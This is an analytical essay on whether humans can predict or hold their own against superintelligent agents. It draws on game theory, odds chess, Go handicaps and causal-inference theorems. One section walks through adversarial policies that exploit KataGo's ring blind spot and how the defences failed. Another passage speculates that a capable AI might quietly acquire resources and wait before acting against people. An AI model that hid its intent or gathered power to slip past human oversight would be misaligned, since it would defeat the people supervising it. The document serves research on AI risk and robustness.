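The second premise depends on two claims: a sufficiently intelligent agent can use any mechanism sufficiently simpler than itself, and a safety predictor has to be simpler than the agent. One objection to the first claim is that engineers could keep the predictor, or the agent's own code, from the agent. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this ad hoc, because they can't see how to build a flexible learner that can't learn one fairly simple thing. But using a predictor takes data as well as ability. A neurologist who understands brains still doesn't know what her own neurons are doing. If engineers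 based their forecast on measurements from inside the machine, they would only have to withhold those measurements. Keeping them from a much more capable agent that wanted them might be a difficult security problem, but that doesn't show that a predictor is impossible.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that a predictor more complex than the agent might itself be intelligent and need a predictor of its own. They admit that a predictor could be complex without being intelligent, but see no reason to expect that. Formal verification is at least a partial example of such a predictor. A proof that an operating system is correct can be many times longer than the system's code, and a computer can check it line by line without general intelligence. Nobody has shown how to write such a proof covering everything a large trained AI system might do.

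### Whether probable safety is enough

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument is a challenge to provably safe AI. They concede that it doesn't rule out uncertain predictions, which include most useful ones. To rule those out, the first premise would have to be that no agent can predict its own decisions even with high probability. That is false, since a person can be fairly confident, without thinking about it, that they won't have ice cream for dinner.

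They have two replies to anyone who would accept less. First, they say a forecast about an AI system that could end human life needs a proven error margin, and no method produces one for systems likely to be generally intelligent. The margin matters because a risk that sounds safe for one system may be far too high for an industry. If a checker approves 500 systems and each has an independent 0.1% chance of being unsafe, the chance that at least one is unsafe is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. This reply is persuasive as a demand on developers, but it concerns how much risk to accept and doesn't show that forecasts are impossible.

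Their second reply relies on the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take it to mean that anything that controls a system must have the same structure as that system. A controller for a superintelligence would then be about as complex and as dangerous as the superintelligence. But a controller only needs to track the differences that matter for its task. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room warm by distinguishing only "too cold" from "warm enough", without representing how the air moves. Controlling a superintelligence may require tracking very many differences, but the theorem doesn't establish that it does.

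### Predicting the large features

Observers who don't need every detail still need a description of the future that omits those details and obeys rules they can follow. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for such descriptions in cellular automata. In the simplest of these, a row of black and white cells changes step by step, and each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. Stephen Wolfram, who studied all of them, suggested that many of the complex ones are computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no shortcut. Under such a rule, finding the state of the row after a million steps takes as much work as going through all million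 steps.

Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single coarse cell, and searched for a new rule that would govern the coarse cells exactly. The requirement is

C(f_A^(T·t)(a)) = f_B^t(C(a))

Here a is the starting row, f_A is the original rule, f_B is the coarse rule, C replaces blocks with coarse cells, and T is the number of original steps in one coarse step. Running the original rule for T·t steps and then applying C must give the same row as applying C first and then running the coarse rule for t steps.

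Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. If an observer groups its cells in threes and counts a block as black only when all three cells are black, the blocks follow rule 128, under which a block stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black. A solid black stretch nine blocks wide therefore loses a block from each end at every coarse step and disappears after five coarse steps, or fifteen original ones. The observer can predict this without working out the surrounding pattern. Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 rules. They don't know whether they failed on the other 16 for lack of computing power or for some deeper reason.

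So a system can be unpredictable in detail but predictable in outline, though nobody has proved that rule 146, the best example, is irreducible. Rule 110 is irreducible, because it can carry out any computation that a computer can. The only very simple elementary rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld found as a coarse description of rule 110 tracks a five-cell pattern, white-black-white-black-white, which rule 110 never produces. It correctly predicts that this pattern will not appear after the start, but that forecast is nearly useless. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) therefore goes too far when it cites rule 110 as a case where coarse description yields a much simpler, predictable system, and when it extends the lesson to all the natural and social sciences.

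A longer paper by Israeli and Goldenfeld, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, argues that the chance of finding a coarse description approaches certainty as the blocks get larger. But Israeli and Goldenfeld could keep whichever grouping gave a workable rule. Someone who wants to know whether an AI system will harm people can't swap that question for an easier one. Cellular automata also have no goals. An agent that corrects for obstacles, as the driver does on the way to the airport, may be easier to predict in outline than an automaton, but only in the respects its goal covers.

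Attempts to identify large features of a superintelligent future that might be predictable go back to 1998, when the economist Hanson published *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. It collected comments from 13 people on Vinge's claim that the future beyond the singularity is unknowable, along with Vinge's replies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a comment that Yampolskiy quotes at length, predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several agents competed, he expected that economic reasoning could be used to predict some of their behaviour. He also thought the makers of the first superintelligence could influence its values, and that the world would probably settle into whatever state those values ranked highest. The physicist Michael Nielsen proposed using the laws of physics to rule out possibilities.

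Some of these forecasts are more secure than others. Nielsen's exclusions require knowledge only of physics, not of the agent. The forecast of expansion into space relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that many different goals favour the same intermediate steps. Expansion is one such step because almost any goal is easier to reach with more matter and energy. The forecast from the makers' values is the most informative but the least secure. It fails if the agent ends up with values its makers didn't intend, and Bostrom conceded that even if people knew what the agent valued, they might be unable to work out which arrangement of matter would satisfy it best.

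In his replies, Vinge settled for a milder claim, that progress under superhuman intelligence would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He still intuitively favoured the strong version, but found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. He had once suggested that after the singularity, any goal that humans could state and objectively measure would be attainable, and he agreed that Nielsen had found clear exceptions. In *Singularity*, a post to the email discussion that followed, Hanson (1998) concluded that Vinge didn't literally mean "unknowable".

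In the same discussion, Finney (1998) argued that people might predict some of a superintelligence's behaviour, just as ants predict some of ours. But what the weaker party can predict may not include what matters most to it. Ants may come to expect crumbs around a picnic table but have no warning that someone is about to pave over their nest.

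## The view that a weaker party can often hold its own

A weaker party can sometimes do well without predicting anything the stronger one will do. The game may be so simple that extra intelligence gives no advantage, the weaker side may start far enough ahead, or the stronger side may have a flaw. Chance may also limit both sides. There are real examples of each, but all depend on conditions that often don't hold outside games.

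### Games with a known best strategy

A person can memorize perfect play at tic-tac-toe and so can always draw. Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved in 2007 that perfect play by both sides in checkers also ends in a draw, but the proof uses a database of trillions of endgame positions. A person using the team's program could draw against any opponent, however intelligent, while the same person without it would lose to a strong machine. A known best strategy therefore protects a weaker player only if that player can carry it out.

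In some games the best strategy is to be unpredictable. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails at the same moment. Suppose Ann wins $1 from her opponent if the coins match and loses $1 if they differ. If Ann shows heads with probability p and her opponent does so with probability q, her average winnings per round are

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) − p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

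If Ann decides by tossing a fair coin, p is ½, the first factor is zero, and she breaks even on average whatever q is. This holds even against a superintelligence that knows what she is doing, as long as it can't see or influence the toss. But if she shows heads 60% of the time, an opponent who notices can show tails every time and win an average of 20 cents a round.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options has a value v that works like this. A zero-sum game is one where whatever one player wins, the other loses. If x and y are the players' strategies, which may involve chance, and E(x, y) is the first player's average winnings, then

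v = maxₓ min_y E(x, y) = min_y maxₓ E(x, y)

The first player has a strategy that earns at least v on average against any opponent, and the second player has one that concedes at most v on average.

What Ann can guarantee depends on the game's payoffs. If she won $1 for a match but lost $2 for a mismatch, the best she could guarantee would be an average loss of 50 cents a round. Tossing a coin also keeps her from profiting from a foolish opponent. But she needs the coin, because people who try to make up random sequences in their heads fall into habits. In the 1950s, engineers at Bell Labs built simple machines that beat people at matching pennies by detecting those habits.

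### How much larger a machine must be to exploit a smaller one

Suppose Ann can't toss a coin each round and must settle everything in advance. In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1993), the economist Elchanan Ben-Porath studied players who each choose a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and the other side's move determines which state comes next. The players may choose their machines at random, but once play starts the machines leave nothing to chance. Ben-Porath asked how much larger one machine must be to do better than the value of the game over a long series of rounds. If the smaller machine may have n states and the larger one m(n), the larger machine's advantage disappears as n grows, provided that

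log m(n) / n → 0

In other words, the larger machine has to be exponentially larger to keep an advantage.

Matching pennies shows where the exponential comes from. Ann tosses a coin 20 times before the game and builds a 20-state machine that repeats the resulting sequence. Her opponent can build a machine that stores her last 20 moves and predicts that they will repeat. It breaks even on average for the first 20 rounds and wins every round after that. But it needs a state for every possible sequence of 20 moves, or 2^20 = 1,048,576 states. Each state Ann adds to her machine doubles the number this opponent needs, and Ben-Porath's theorem implies that no other design avoids exponential growth.

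This offers little reassurance, because a million states amount to only 20 bits of memory. A laptop with a gigabyte of free memory could record a repeating sequence of several billion moves. So a person who relies on a memorized sequence, however random it looked at first, will soon lose to an ordinary computer, and would be much better protected by choosing each move with fresh coin tosses.

Both results require three things. The players must know the game, meaning all the options and the payoff from each combination. Their interests must be directly opposed. The weaker player must also be able to compute the right strategy and follow it. Chess meets the first two conditions but not the third, since nobody knows whether its value is a win, a loss or a draw. A contract negotiation fails the second, because both sides can gain from a deal. A negotiator can still secure a minimum by walking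 away, but that may be far worse than a deal she could have had, and the theorem doesn't show her how to get that deal. In a rich domain, where she can't list the options, she doesn't know which game she is playing. For example, an opponent could win Ann's money by secretly swapping her coin for a two-headed one, a move outside the game to which she applied von Neumann's theorem.

### Starting with more pieces

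In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel imagines playing chess against a machine a hundred times smarter than humans at every kind of problem. With equal pieces, one of the world's best players could hope for a draw at most. But if the machine had only its king and pawns, Hoel thinks he could beat it easily despite being out of practice. He suggests that in the strategy game StarCraft, a 30-second head start would probably be enough for great players to win consistently. He concludes that a lone superintelligence would have no path to victory against humanity, which starts with nearly all the territory and resources.

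Hoel is surely right about the king and pawns, but recent chess matches show that the head start often has to be larger than people expect. Leela's developers have built versions for games at odds, in which the program starts without one of its pieces. By the usual count, a knight is worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine, and masters normally resign if they lose a knight for nothing. The scores below come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) and *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), from VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, a Vietnamese news report, and from a forum post by the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who helps run the project (Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*). Blitz games give each player a few minutes, and classical games an hour or more.

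| Leela starts without | Human side | Speed | Score, humans–Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen (human lacks a knight) | Jeffery Xiong, rated over 2700 at blitz | Blitz | 20–14 |
| Queen (human lacks a knight) | Felix Xie, international master | Blitz | 25–32 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50, average rating 2714 | Blitz | 14½–44½ |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | 4½–9½ |
| Rook | Players in Jerusalem, average rating 2166 | Classical | 9–22 |
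| Knight | David Navara | Rapid and blitz | 7–3 |
| Knight | Awonder Liang | Rapid and blitz | 4½–9½ |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | 2–14 |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin, rated 2473 | Classical | 4½–3½ |

The queen-for-knight challenge carried a $300 prize and, at the slower of its speeds, ran for more than 400 games against international masters and grandmasters. Xiong was the only player to finish ahead, and even he had a losing record on his first day. At full queen odds, where the human keeps both knights, a player needs nearly the strength of an international master to break even at blitz.

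Time to think helps the human a lot. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that at rook odds its program performs about 600 rating points better in blitz than in classical games. In classical games, it estimates that a human would break even with a rating of about 2400 at rook odds or 2600 at knight odds. Benjamin, who was 60 and well past his peak, had an hour per game plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela replied at once. He won the first two games by steering into closed positions with locked pawns, a traditional weakness of chess programs.

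An extra rook isn't enough to beat Leela without accurate play. In Jerusalem, nobody beat Leela at rook odds with an accuracy below 97%, and some players lost with 90% to 92%. Lichess calculates accuracy by comparing a player's moves with Stockfish's analysis. Leela kept the position complicated and won back a little at a time until its opponent made a serious mistake. This fits the point that a few decisive moves separate strong players from weak ones, since a human with an extra rook still has to find those moves.

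The head start a human needs can also grow without any change to the rules. In March 2024, Navara beat the ordinary version of Leela. According to VnExpress, Liang later lost at the same odds to a version made for odds play. A head start that was enough against one program may be too small against its successor, and the human might only learn this by losing.

Go players even out a game by giving the weaker player extra stones. *Humans strike back* (2026), in The Korea Times, reported that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat the leading Go program KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone head start. This surprised people who had thought he might need even six stones. The two stones were worth about 18 points at the start. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, described a game in which Shin chose a long opening sequence that used up much of the board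 and left KataGo less room to catch up. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and couldn't calculate while he was thinking.

The result was impressive, but three games are a small sample. A player with a 35% chance in each game would still win at least two of three about 28% of the time. Shin said that he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently at two stones. He lost the first game after his estimated chance of winning had passed 99%, according to IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*, and he said before the match that winning an even game was currently impossible. He also thought KataGo was too "perfect" to take desperate risks when behind. If he was right, a program built to play from behind, like Leela's odds versions, might be evenly matched with him at a smaller handicap. The commentator Park Jung-sang credited the result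 to ten years of training with AI, and thought that without it even three stones would have been difficult for a human. A weaker party can therefore narrow the gap if it has the chance to study the stronger one.

Hoel's argument is weaker when it moves from games to the real world. In odds chess, the organizers fix the head start and everyone can see how large it is. A capable AI system might acquire resources before anyone treats it as an opponent, and if it recognized that its position was hopeless, it would have a reason to wait for a better one. One of Hoel's readers replied that people may hand over control because they trust a superior system to decide for them, which would give the head start to the AI instead of to humanity.

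### The blind spot in KataGo

A stronger player may also have a weakness unrelated to its average strength. In game theory, a player's exploitability is how much more than the value of the game the best possible opponent could win against it. A player who follows von Neumann's strategy has zero exploitability. No program can compute perfect play in full-size Go, so KataGo must have weaknesses, though they might have been too hard for anyone to find.

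In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, which they called an adversary, to beat the Go program KataGo. KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. The adversary trained against a frozen copy of KataGo, and could query that copy for its move in any position while searching for its own. It started from random play and practised on weaker versions of KataGo before facing the strongest.

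The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing early, when the scoring rules gave the adversary more points. It beat KataGo 99.9% of the time, but only when KataGo played without searching ahead. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing too soon and trained another adversary, which lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. This adversary won 97% of its games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to play well above the level of the best humans. Even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, the adversary won 72% of 50 games.

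KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until one move before. Yet the adversary plays Go badly and loses to amateurs, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. A rating scale such as Elo can't represent this loop, since it gives each player a single number and always favours the player with the higher one.

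Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, then learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. He beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time, with no help from a computer during play. He even won after giving the bot nine stones, a head start that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the same attack against several other top programs.

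This is the clearest case of a human beating a much stronger player on even terms or worse, but a program found the weakness first. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many amateurs and professionals had used it, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this flaw. Training the program that found it took about 2,200 GPU-days, roughly 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It also required a copy of KataGo that didn't learn from its losses, so that failed attempts had no consequences. Someone facing a powerful agent for the first time, with one chance and no copy to practice against, would be in a much worse position.

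KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. However, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that new adversaries could beat the defended program. One induced KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, and won 91% of games when KataGo used a modest amount of search that was still enough for superhuman play. Another used a larger ring and won 56% of games against a network from May 2024, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

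Tseng and colleagues also tried two stronger defences. The first put KataGo through nine rounds in which it learned to resist the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat it again. The final version of KataGo almost always beat the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary still won 42% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train that final version, won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. The second defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, the type behind modern language models. A retrained adversary beat the transformer in 78% of games.

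These defences made attacks require more computing power, and more search usually helped. *ResTNet* (2024) mixes the two types of network and reports that the original attack succeeded much less often, down from an average of about 70%. But resisting a known attack is easier than resisting one trained against the new defence. Tseng and colleagues found no defence that withstood newly trained attackers, and human experts could carry out several of the new attacks by hand. The strongest KataGo network they tested dates from May 2024, so their results don't show how vulnerable the version Shin played was. The accounts of his match describe careful territorial play rather than the ring attack.

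Defending KataGo was difficult even though every legal move in Go was known, which is some reason to expect flaws in systems that act in richer domains. It is a weaker reason to expect that people will find those flaws in time or be able to use them. A flaw can also hurt the people relying on a system as easily as it helps an opponent. If a system managing a power grid had a flaw like KataGo's, it could be confident just before a disaster.

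### Chaos and steering

Some tasks leave little room above human ability because they are so hard that nobody can do them well. Heninger and Johnson, in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that predicting chaotic systems is often such a task. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If ε is the error in the first measurement, λ is its rate of growth and Δ is the largest error a useful forecast can have, the forecast stays useful for a time

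T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε)

The length of a useful forecast grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision. Suppose errors double every day and forecasts are good for ten days. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds about ten days, and measuring a million times more precisely adds about twenty. Eventually the remaining uncertainty is at the scale of atoms, where quantum physics prevents anyone from removing it. Heninger and Johnson give the example of weather, where detailed forecasts become worse than historical averages after about ten days. More intelligence could extend that period, but not indefinitely.

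They think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable too. A superintelligence would then find it harder to manipulate a person precisely over a long period, because it couldn't foresee the person's response to everything it might say. They acknowledge that it's still unsettled how far chaos in individual neurons affects a whole brain. They also accept that the statistics of a chaotic system can be predictable when the details aren't, as with the outline of some cellular automata.

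Several readers replied that an agent rarely needs a long forecast to get what it wants. An expert pinball player can't calculate where the ball will be in a minute, but can keep hitting it back to where the next shot is easy. In the example above, an agent that measures the system and corrects the error each day only has to deal with one day's growth in the error. Hoel asks how a superintelligence could conquer the world if it can't predict next week's weather, and one of his readers answered that some plans work in any weather.

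I think this reply succeeds against the claim that chaos makes powerful agents ineffective, but an agent can steer a chaotic system only if it keeps observing the system, keeps acting on it and has enough influence to correct it. Other agents may also resist. One reader of Heninger and Johnson suggested that if a manipulator needed to keep nudging a person, a retreat into nature might be enough to remove the influence. So chaos can protect people who are able to cut off contact, but it does much less for those who consult the same agent every day.

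### Forecasting and persuasion near a ceiling

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They argue that chess is a poor guide to most real tasks, because few tasks expose human limitations so badly. They also argue that much human error in other tasks is irreducible because it comes from chance in the events themselves, which puts a ceiling on performance.

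If this view is right, a system could be far better than humans at mathematics and still predict elections no better than a good team of forecasters. The comparison with teams is also fair, because nobody supervising a powerful system would have to work alone, and a person with a calculator, a database and some colleagues is a better opponent than a person alone.

But the existence of a ceiling doesn't show that people are close to it. Sotala makes this point in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, in reply to earlier arguments from unpredictability. He also cites research by the psychologist James Shanteau, who classed chess masters and weather forecasters among the professions with good expert performance and stockbrokers and intelligence analysts among those with bad. Shanteau attributed the difference partly to feedback, since weather forecasters make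 the same kind of prediction repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. Poor human forecasts in politics may therefore reflect a shortage of practice as well as irreducible chance. An AI system would have just as few new elections to learn from, but it could study far more past ones than any person could.

Small advantages can also add up. Someone with a 52% chance of winning each even-money bet has about an 89% chance of being ahead after a thousand bets. Limits on forecasting an event also matter less to an agent that can influence it. For example, if a campaign manager can change an undecided voter's choice, she doesn't need to predict it.

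Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion covers only persuading people to act "against their own self-interest", which makes it narrower but more plausible. People are harder to persuade when they stand to lose by agreeing, so a study in which listeners merely change an opinion doesn't test the prediction. Experiments that compare AI systems with expert human persuaders are better evidence when the listeners have money or something else at stake. But a dishonest persuader seldom asks people to do something they can see is bad for them. A fraudster who sells worthless shares tells buyers that they will get rich, so they buy out of self-interest.

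## What the goal tells you when the agent's information is hidden

Doubt about what an agent wants weakens many forecasts of its behaviour. But even an observer who knows the agent's utility function U exactly can find it hard to predict a choice between two options if she doesn't know the agent's information state I.

### A driver with two routes

A driver wants the fastest trip into town. The highway takes 30 minutes, or 90 if it is closed and he has to follow a diversion. The back road always takes 50. An observer who knows all this and thinks there is a 10% chance of a closure works out the average time by highway as

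0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 90 = 36 minutes

That is less than 50, so she predicts the highway. She would predict the same for any chance of closure below one in three.

If the driver knows only what she knows, her prediction will be right. But if he has already seen the barriers across the entrance, he will take the back road, even though he wants exactly what she thought he wanted. Her error was about his information. This driver would take the back road only if he thought the chance of a closure was at least one in three, so when she sees him turn off, she learns that he has some reason to think a closure is more likely than she did. If she is driving the same way, she should follow him.

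Now suppose she knows that he always checks an accurate traffic report before leaving. She should give the highway a 90% chance and the back road 10%, so she is less sure of his route than she would be with an uninformed driver, who would take the highway every time. But she can be more confident about when he will arrive. The uninformed driver takes 90 minutes on one trip in ten, while the informed one never takes more than 50, and his average falls from 36 minutes to 32. This is Vingean uncertainty on a small scale, and it comes from the traffic report rather than from any difference in intelligence.

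### An agent who knows everything the observer knows

People often predict what someone will do by asking what they would do in that person's place. Suppose the observer is certain that the driver knows everything she knows about the roads, and possibly more. She then has no reason to think his estimate of the chance of a closure is too high or too low, because he would already have taken any such reason into account. She therefore expects his estimate to equal hers on average. So it seems she can predict him from her own beliefs, without tracking his separately.

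That is correct about the average belief but can be badly wrong about the action. If the chance of closure is 40%, the highway takes 54 minutes on average, so the observer would choose the back road herself. But a driver who has read the report knows whether the highway is open, and 60% of the time he will take it, so her own choice is the wrong prediction more often than not. She has to consider what he might have found out, how likely each finding is, and what he would do in each case. There are only two possible findings here, but in a rich domain she couldn't list them all.

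A separate record of the agent's beliefs becomes useful when the observer knows something the agent doesn't. If the observer has just seen a lorry overturn on the highway and knows that the agent's radio is off, she should expect him to take the highway and arrive late. In many real cases, each knows something the other doesn't. A surgeon knows far more about an operation than her patient does, but only the patient knows that he secretly ate breakfast. If he assumes that she knows everything relevant, he will wrongly expect her to postpone the anaesthetic.

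Describing an agent only by its goal is most useful to someone who knows less than the agent. An observer who has read the same traffic report as the driver can predict which turn he will take, so she learns nothing more from the prediction that he will find the fastest way.

### What past behaviour can rule out

An agent's information includes its understanding of cause and effect, as well as facts such as a road closure. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies how much an observer can infer about an agent's choices in a new setting from watching its actions and their results in an old one. The main results assume that the observer knows the agent's utility and has unlimited data from the old setting.

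They represent the agent's understanding as a structural causal model, which lists variables and gives a rule for how each depends on the others and on hidden factors. The agent takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to its own model. The observer can't see that model, but she assumes the agent is grounded, meaning that its beliefs about what would follow each decision in the old setting are correct. In symbols,

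P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every decision d

where V stands for all the variables, P_d for the true probabilities after decision d, and P̂_d for the agent's beliefs about them. This might be a reasonable assumption about a system that learned by trial and error in that setting.

Models that fit the old data perfectly can still make different predictions about the new setting. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision because it is worse than some alternative under every model that fits. They call the agent strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one.

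Their first theorem covers a new setting in which something fixes a variable Z at the value z. Let Y be the agent's utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let c be the circumstances the agent sees when it decides. For each decision d, let s_d be the probability in the old setting that the circumstances are c and Z equals z, let m_d be the agent's average utility in those cases, and let r_d be the probability that Z has some other value. The observer can rule out a decision e if and only if there is another decision d for which

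m_d · s_d / (s_d + r_d)
− (m_e · s_e + r_e) / (s_e + r_e) > 0

The first fraction is the lowest expected utility that d could have in the new setting, and the second is the highest that e could have. The old data show what happened when Z already equalled z, but not what would happen if Z were fixed at z in the remaining cases, whose share is r_d for d and r_e for e. The observer therefore assumes the worst about those cases for d and the best for e. If the first fraction is still larger than the second, a grounded agent will not choose e.

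### The medical example

Bellot and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an AI system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Blood pressure, which can be at level 0 or level 1, also affects recovery. The old data look like this:

| Patient's blood pressure | Share of patients | Treatment 0 works for | Treatment 1 works for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 40% | Half | All |
| Level 0 | 60% | A third | A third |

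Doctors now want to use the system on patients who also take a second drug, which puts everyone's blood pressure at level 1. The system's goal is to maximize the number of recoveries, and the observer knows this.

Treatment 1 looks like the obvious prediction, because it worked for everyone at level 1. But those patients were at level 1 without the drug, and the other 60% may differ from them in some hidden way that the drug doesn't change. The system sees no other circumstances before it decides, so both denominators in the theorem equal 1. The lowest possible advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 is

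0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4

The 0.4 is the share of all patients who were already at level 1 and for whom treatment 1 works. The 0.2 is the corresponding share for treatment 0, and the 0.6 is the share of patients whose response at level 1 nobody has observed. The lowest possible advantage of treatment 0 over treatment 1 is

0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8

Neither number is positive, so the observer can't rule out either treatment, even though she knows the system's utility and everything it has done. Bellot and colleagues give two models that fit all the old data. In the first, treatment 1 would work for 80% of patients taking the second drug, and treatment 0 for 20%. In the second, treatment 1 would work for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. The system would choose treatment 1 if it had learned the first model and treatment 0 if it had learned the second.

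The calculation already uses exact probabilities, so more data of the same kind wouldn't help, but data from a more similar setting would. If 90% of patients had been at level 1 without the drug, with the same success rates at that level, the lowest possible advantage of treatment 1 would be 0.9 − (0.45 + 0.1) = 0.35, and the observer could rule out treatment 0.

The difficulty doesn't come from a capability gap. A medical student who had learned only from the same patients would be just as hard to predict. A more capable system might even be easier to predict, if the observer knew how the second drug works and trusted that the system had figured it out too.

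The theorem also limits only what an observer can know for certain. It gives equal standing to every model that fits the data, including ones no doctor would take seriously. A doctor who understood the second drug might reasonably think it 90% likely that the system would choose treatment 1, and the theorem gives her no reason to abandon that estimate.

### Loosening the assumptions

Bellot and colleagues recalculated the two bounds under other assumptions. A value of −1 means that the old data tell the observer nothing.

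| What the observer assumes | Lowest advantage of treatment 1 | Lowest advantage of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The system is grounded and the drug fixes blood pressure | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The system's beliefs may be slightly wrong | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| 90% of the new patients are at level 1, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| The system counts at least 90% of real recoveries as successes, but may count other results too | −0.64 | −0.82 |
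| Something about blood pressure has changed, but nobody knows what | −1 | −1 |

The last row is an instance of another theorem. If the agent knows that the cause of some variable has changed, but the observer knows nothing about how, then she can't rule out any decision, however much past behaviour she has seen. The row about recoveries drops the assumption that the observer knows the goal exactly. If she knew nothing about how the system's real goal related to recovery, both bounds in that row would also fall to −1.

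An agent might also ignore small differences in utility. If it reliably notices only advantages above 0.1, the observer can rule out the alternative only when the lowest advantage is above 0.1, rather than above zero.

Other assumptions make prediction easier. If the agent is grounded in several settings, the observer can use whichever gives her the tightest bounds. It also helps if she knows something about the causes behind the data, for example that a measured variable accounts for all of the link between blood pressure and recovery except the direct effect of one on the other.

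### Finding out what the agent believes

An observer can learn more by changing the setting. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes an agent that chooses between two treatments for a patient, where a hidden variable determines which one works. An experimenter knows that the agent wants to cure the patient. She varies the probability that the hidden variable equals 1 and watches when the agent changes its choice.

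The same method works on the driver. Suppose the observer controls the barriers and tells him how often she closes the highway. If he switches to the back road once she closes the highway on more than one day in five, she can infer from his goal and his switching point that he expects a closed highway to take 130 minutes. At that rate of closure, the highway would average 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 130 = 50 minutes, the same as the back road.

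*Math for AI safety* also states a general theorem. If an agent does nearly as well as possible after every local change to its environment, its choices determine an approximate causal model of whatever affects its utility, and the model's error disappears as the agent approaches perfect performance. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends a related result to agents that act partly at random. It shows that you can recover an approximation of the environment from such an agent if it is capable enough, even when it can't observe everything.

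These theorems don't contradict the medical example, because they apply when the observer can see how the agent responds to many deliberate changes, and in that example she could only watch. Making such changes is a powerful method in a laboratory, but she can't use it for settings she can't create or hasn't thought of.

### Predicting language models from one belief

A simpler method is to ask the agent. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested whether a language model's decisions follow from a single degree of belief. The study used nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and 500 cases in each of three domains. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment would produce the higher average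 result.

Each model answered 16 separate prompts about every case. Three asked how likely something was, and thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient or accept a bet. Smolin and Wilder treated the model's belief as a hidden number z between 0 and 1. If p is the probability that the model says yes to a particular decision, they assumed that

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β · log(z / (1 − z))

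where β is positive, so a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. They estimated α and β for each decision from one set of cases. On a separate set, they inferred z from the model's answers about likelihood and used it to predict the decisions, and then did the reverse.

The most capable models were highly predictable. The predictions put two cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models scored much lower, and predictability broadly rose with general capability.

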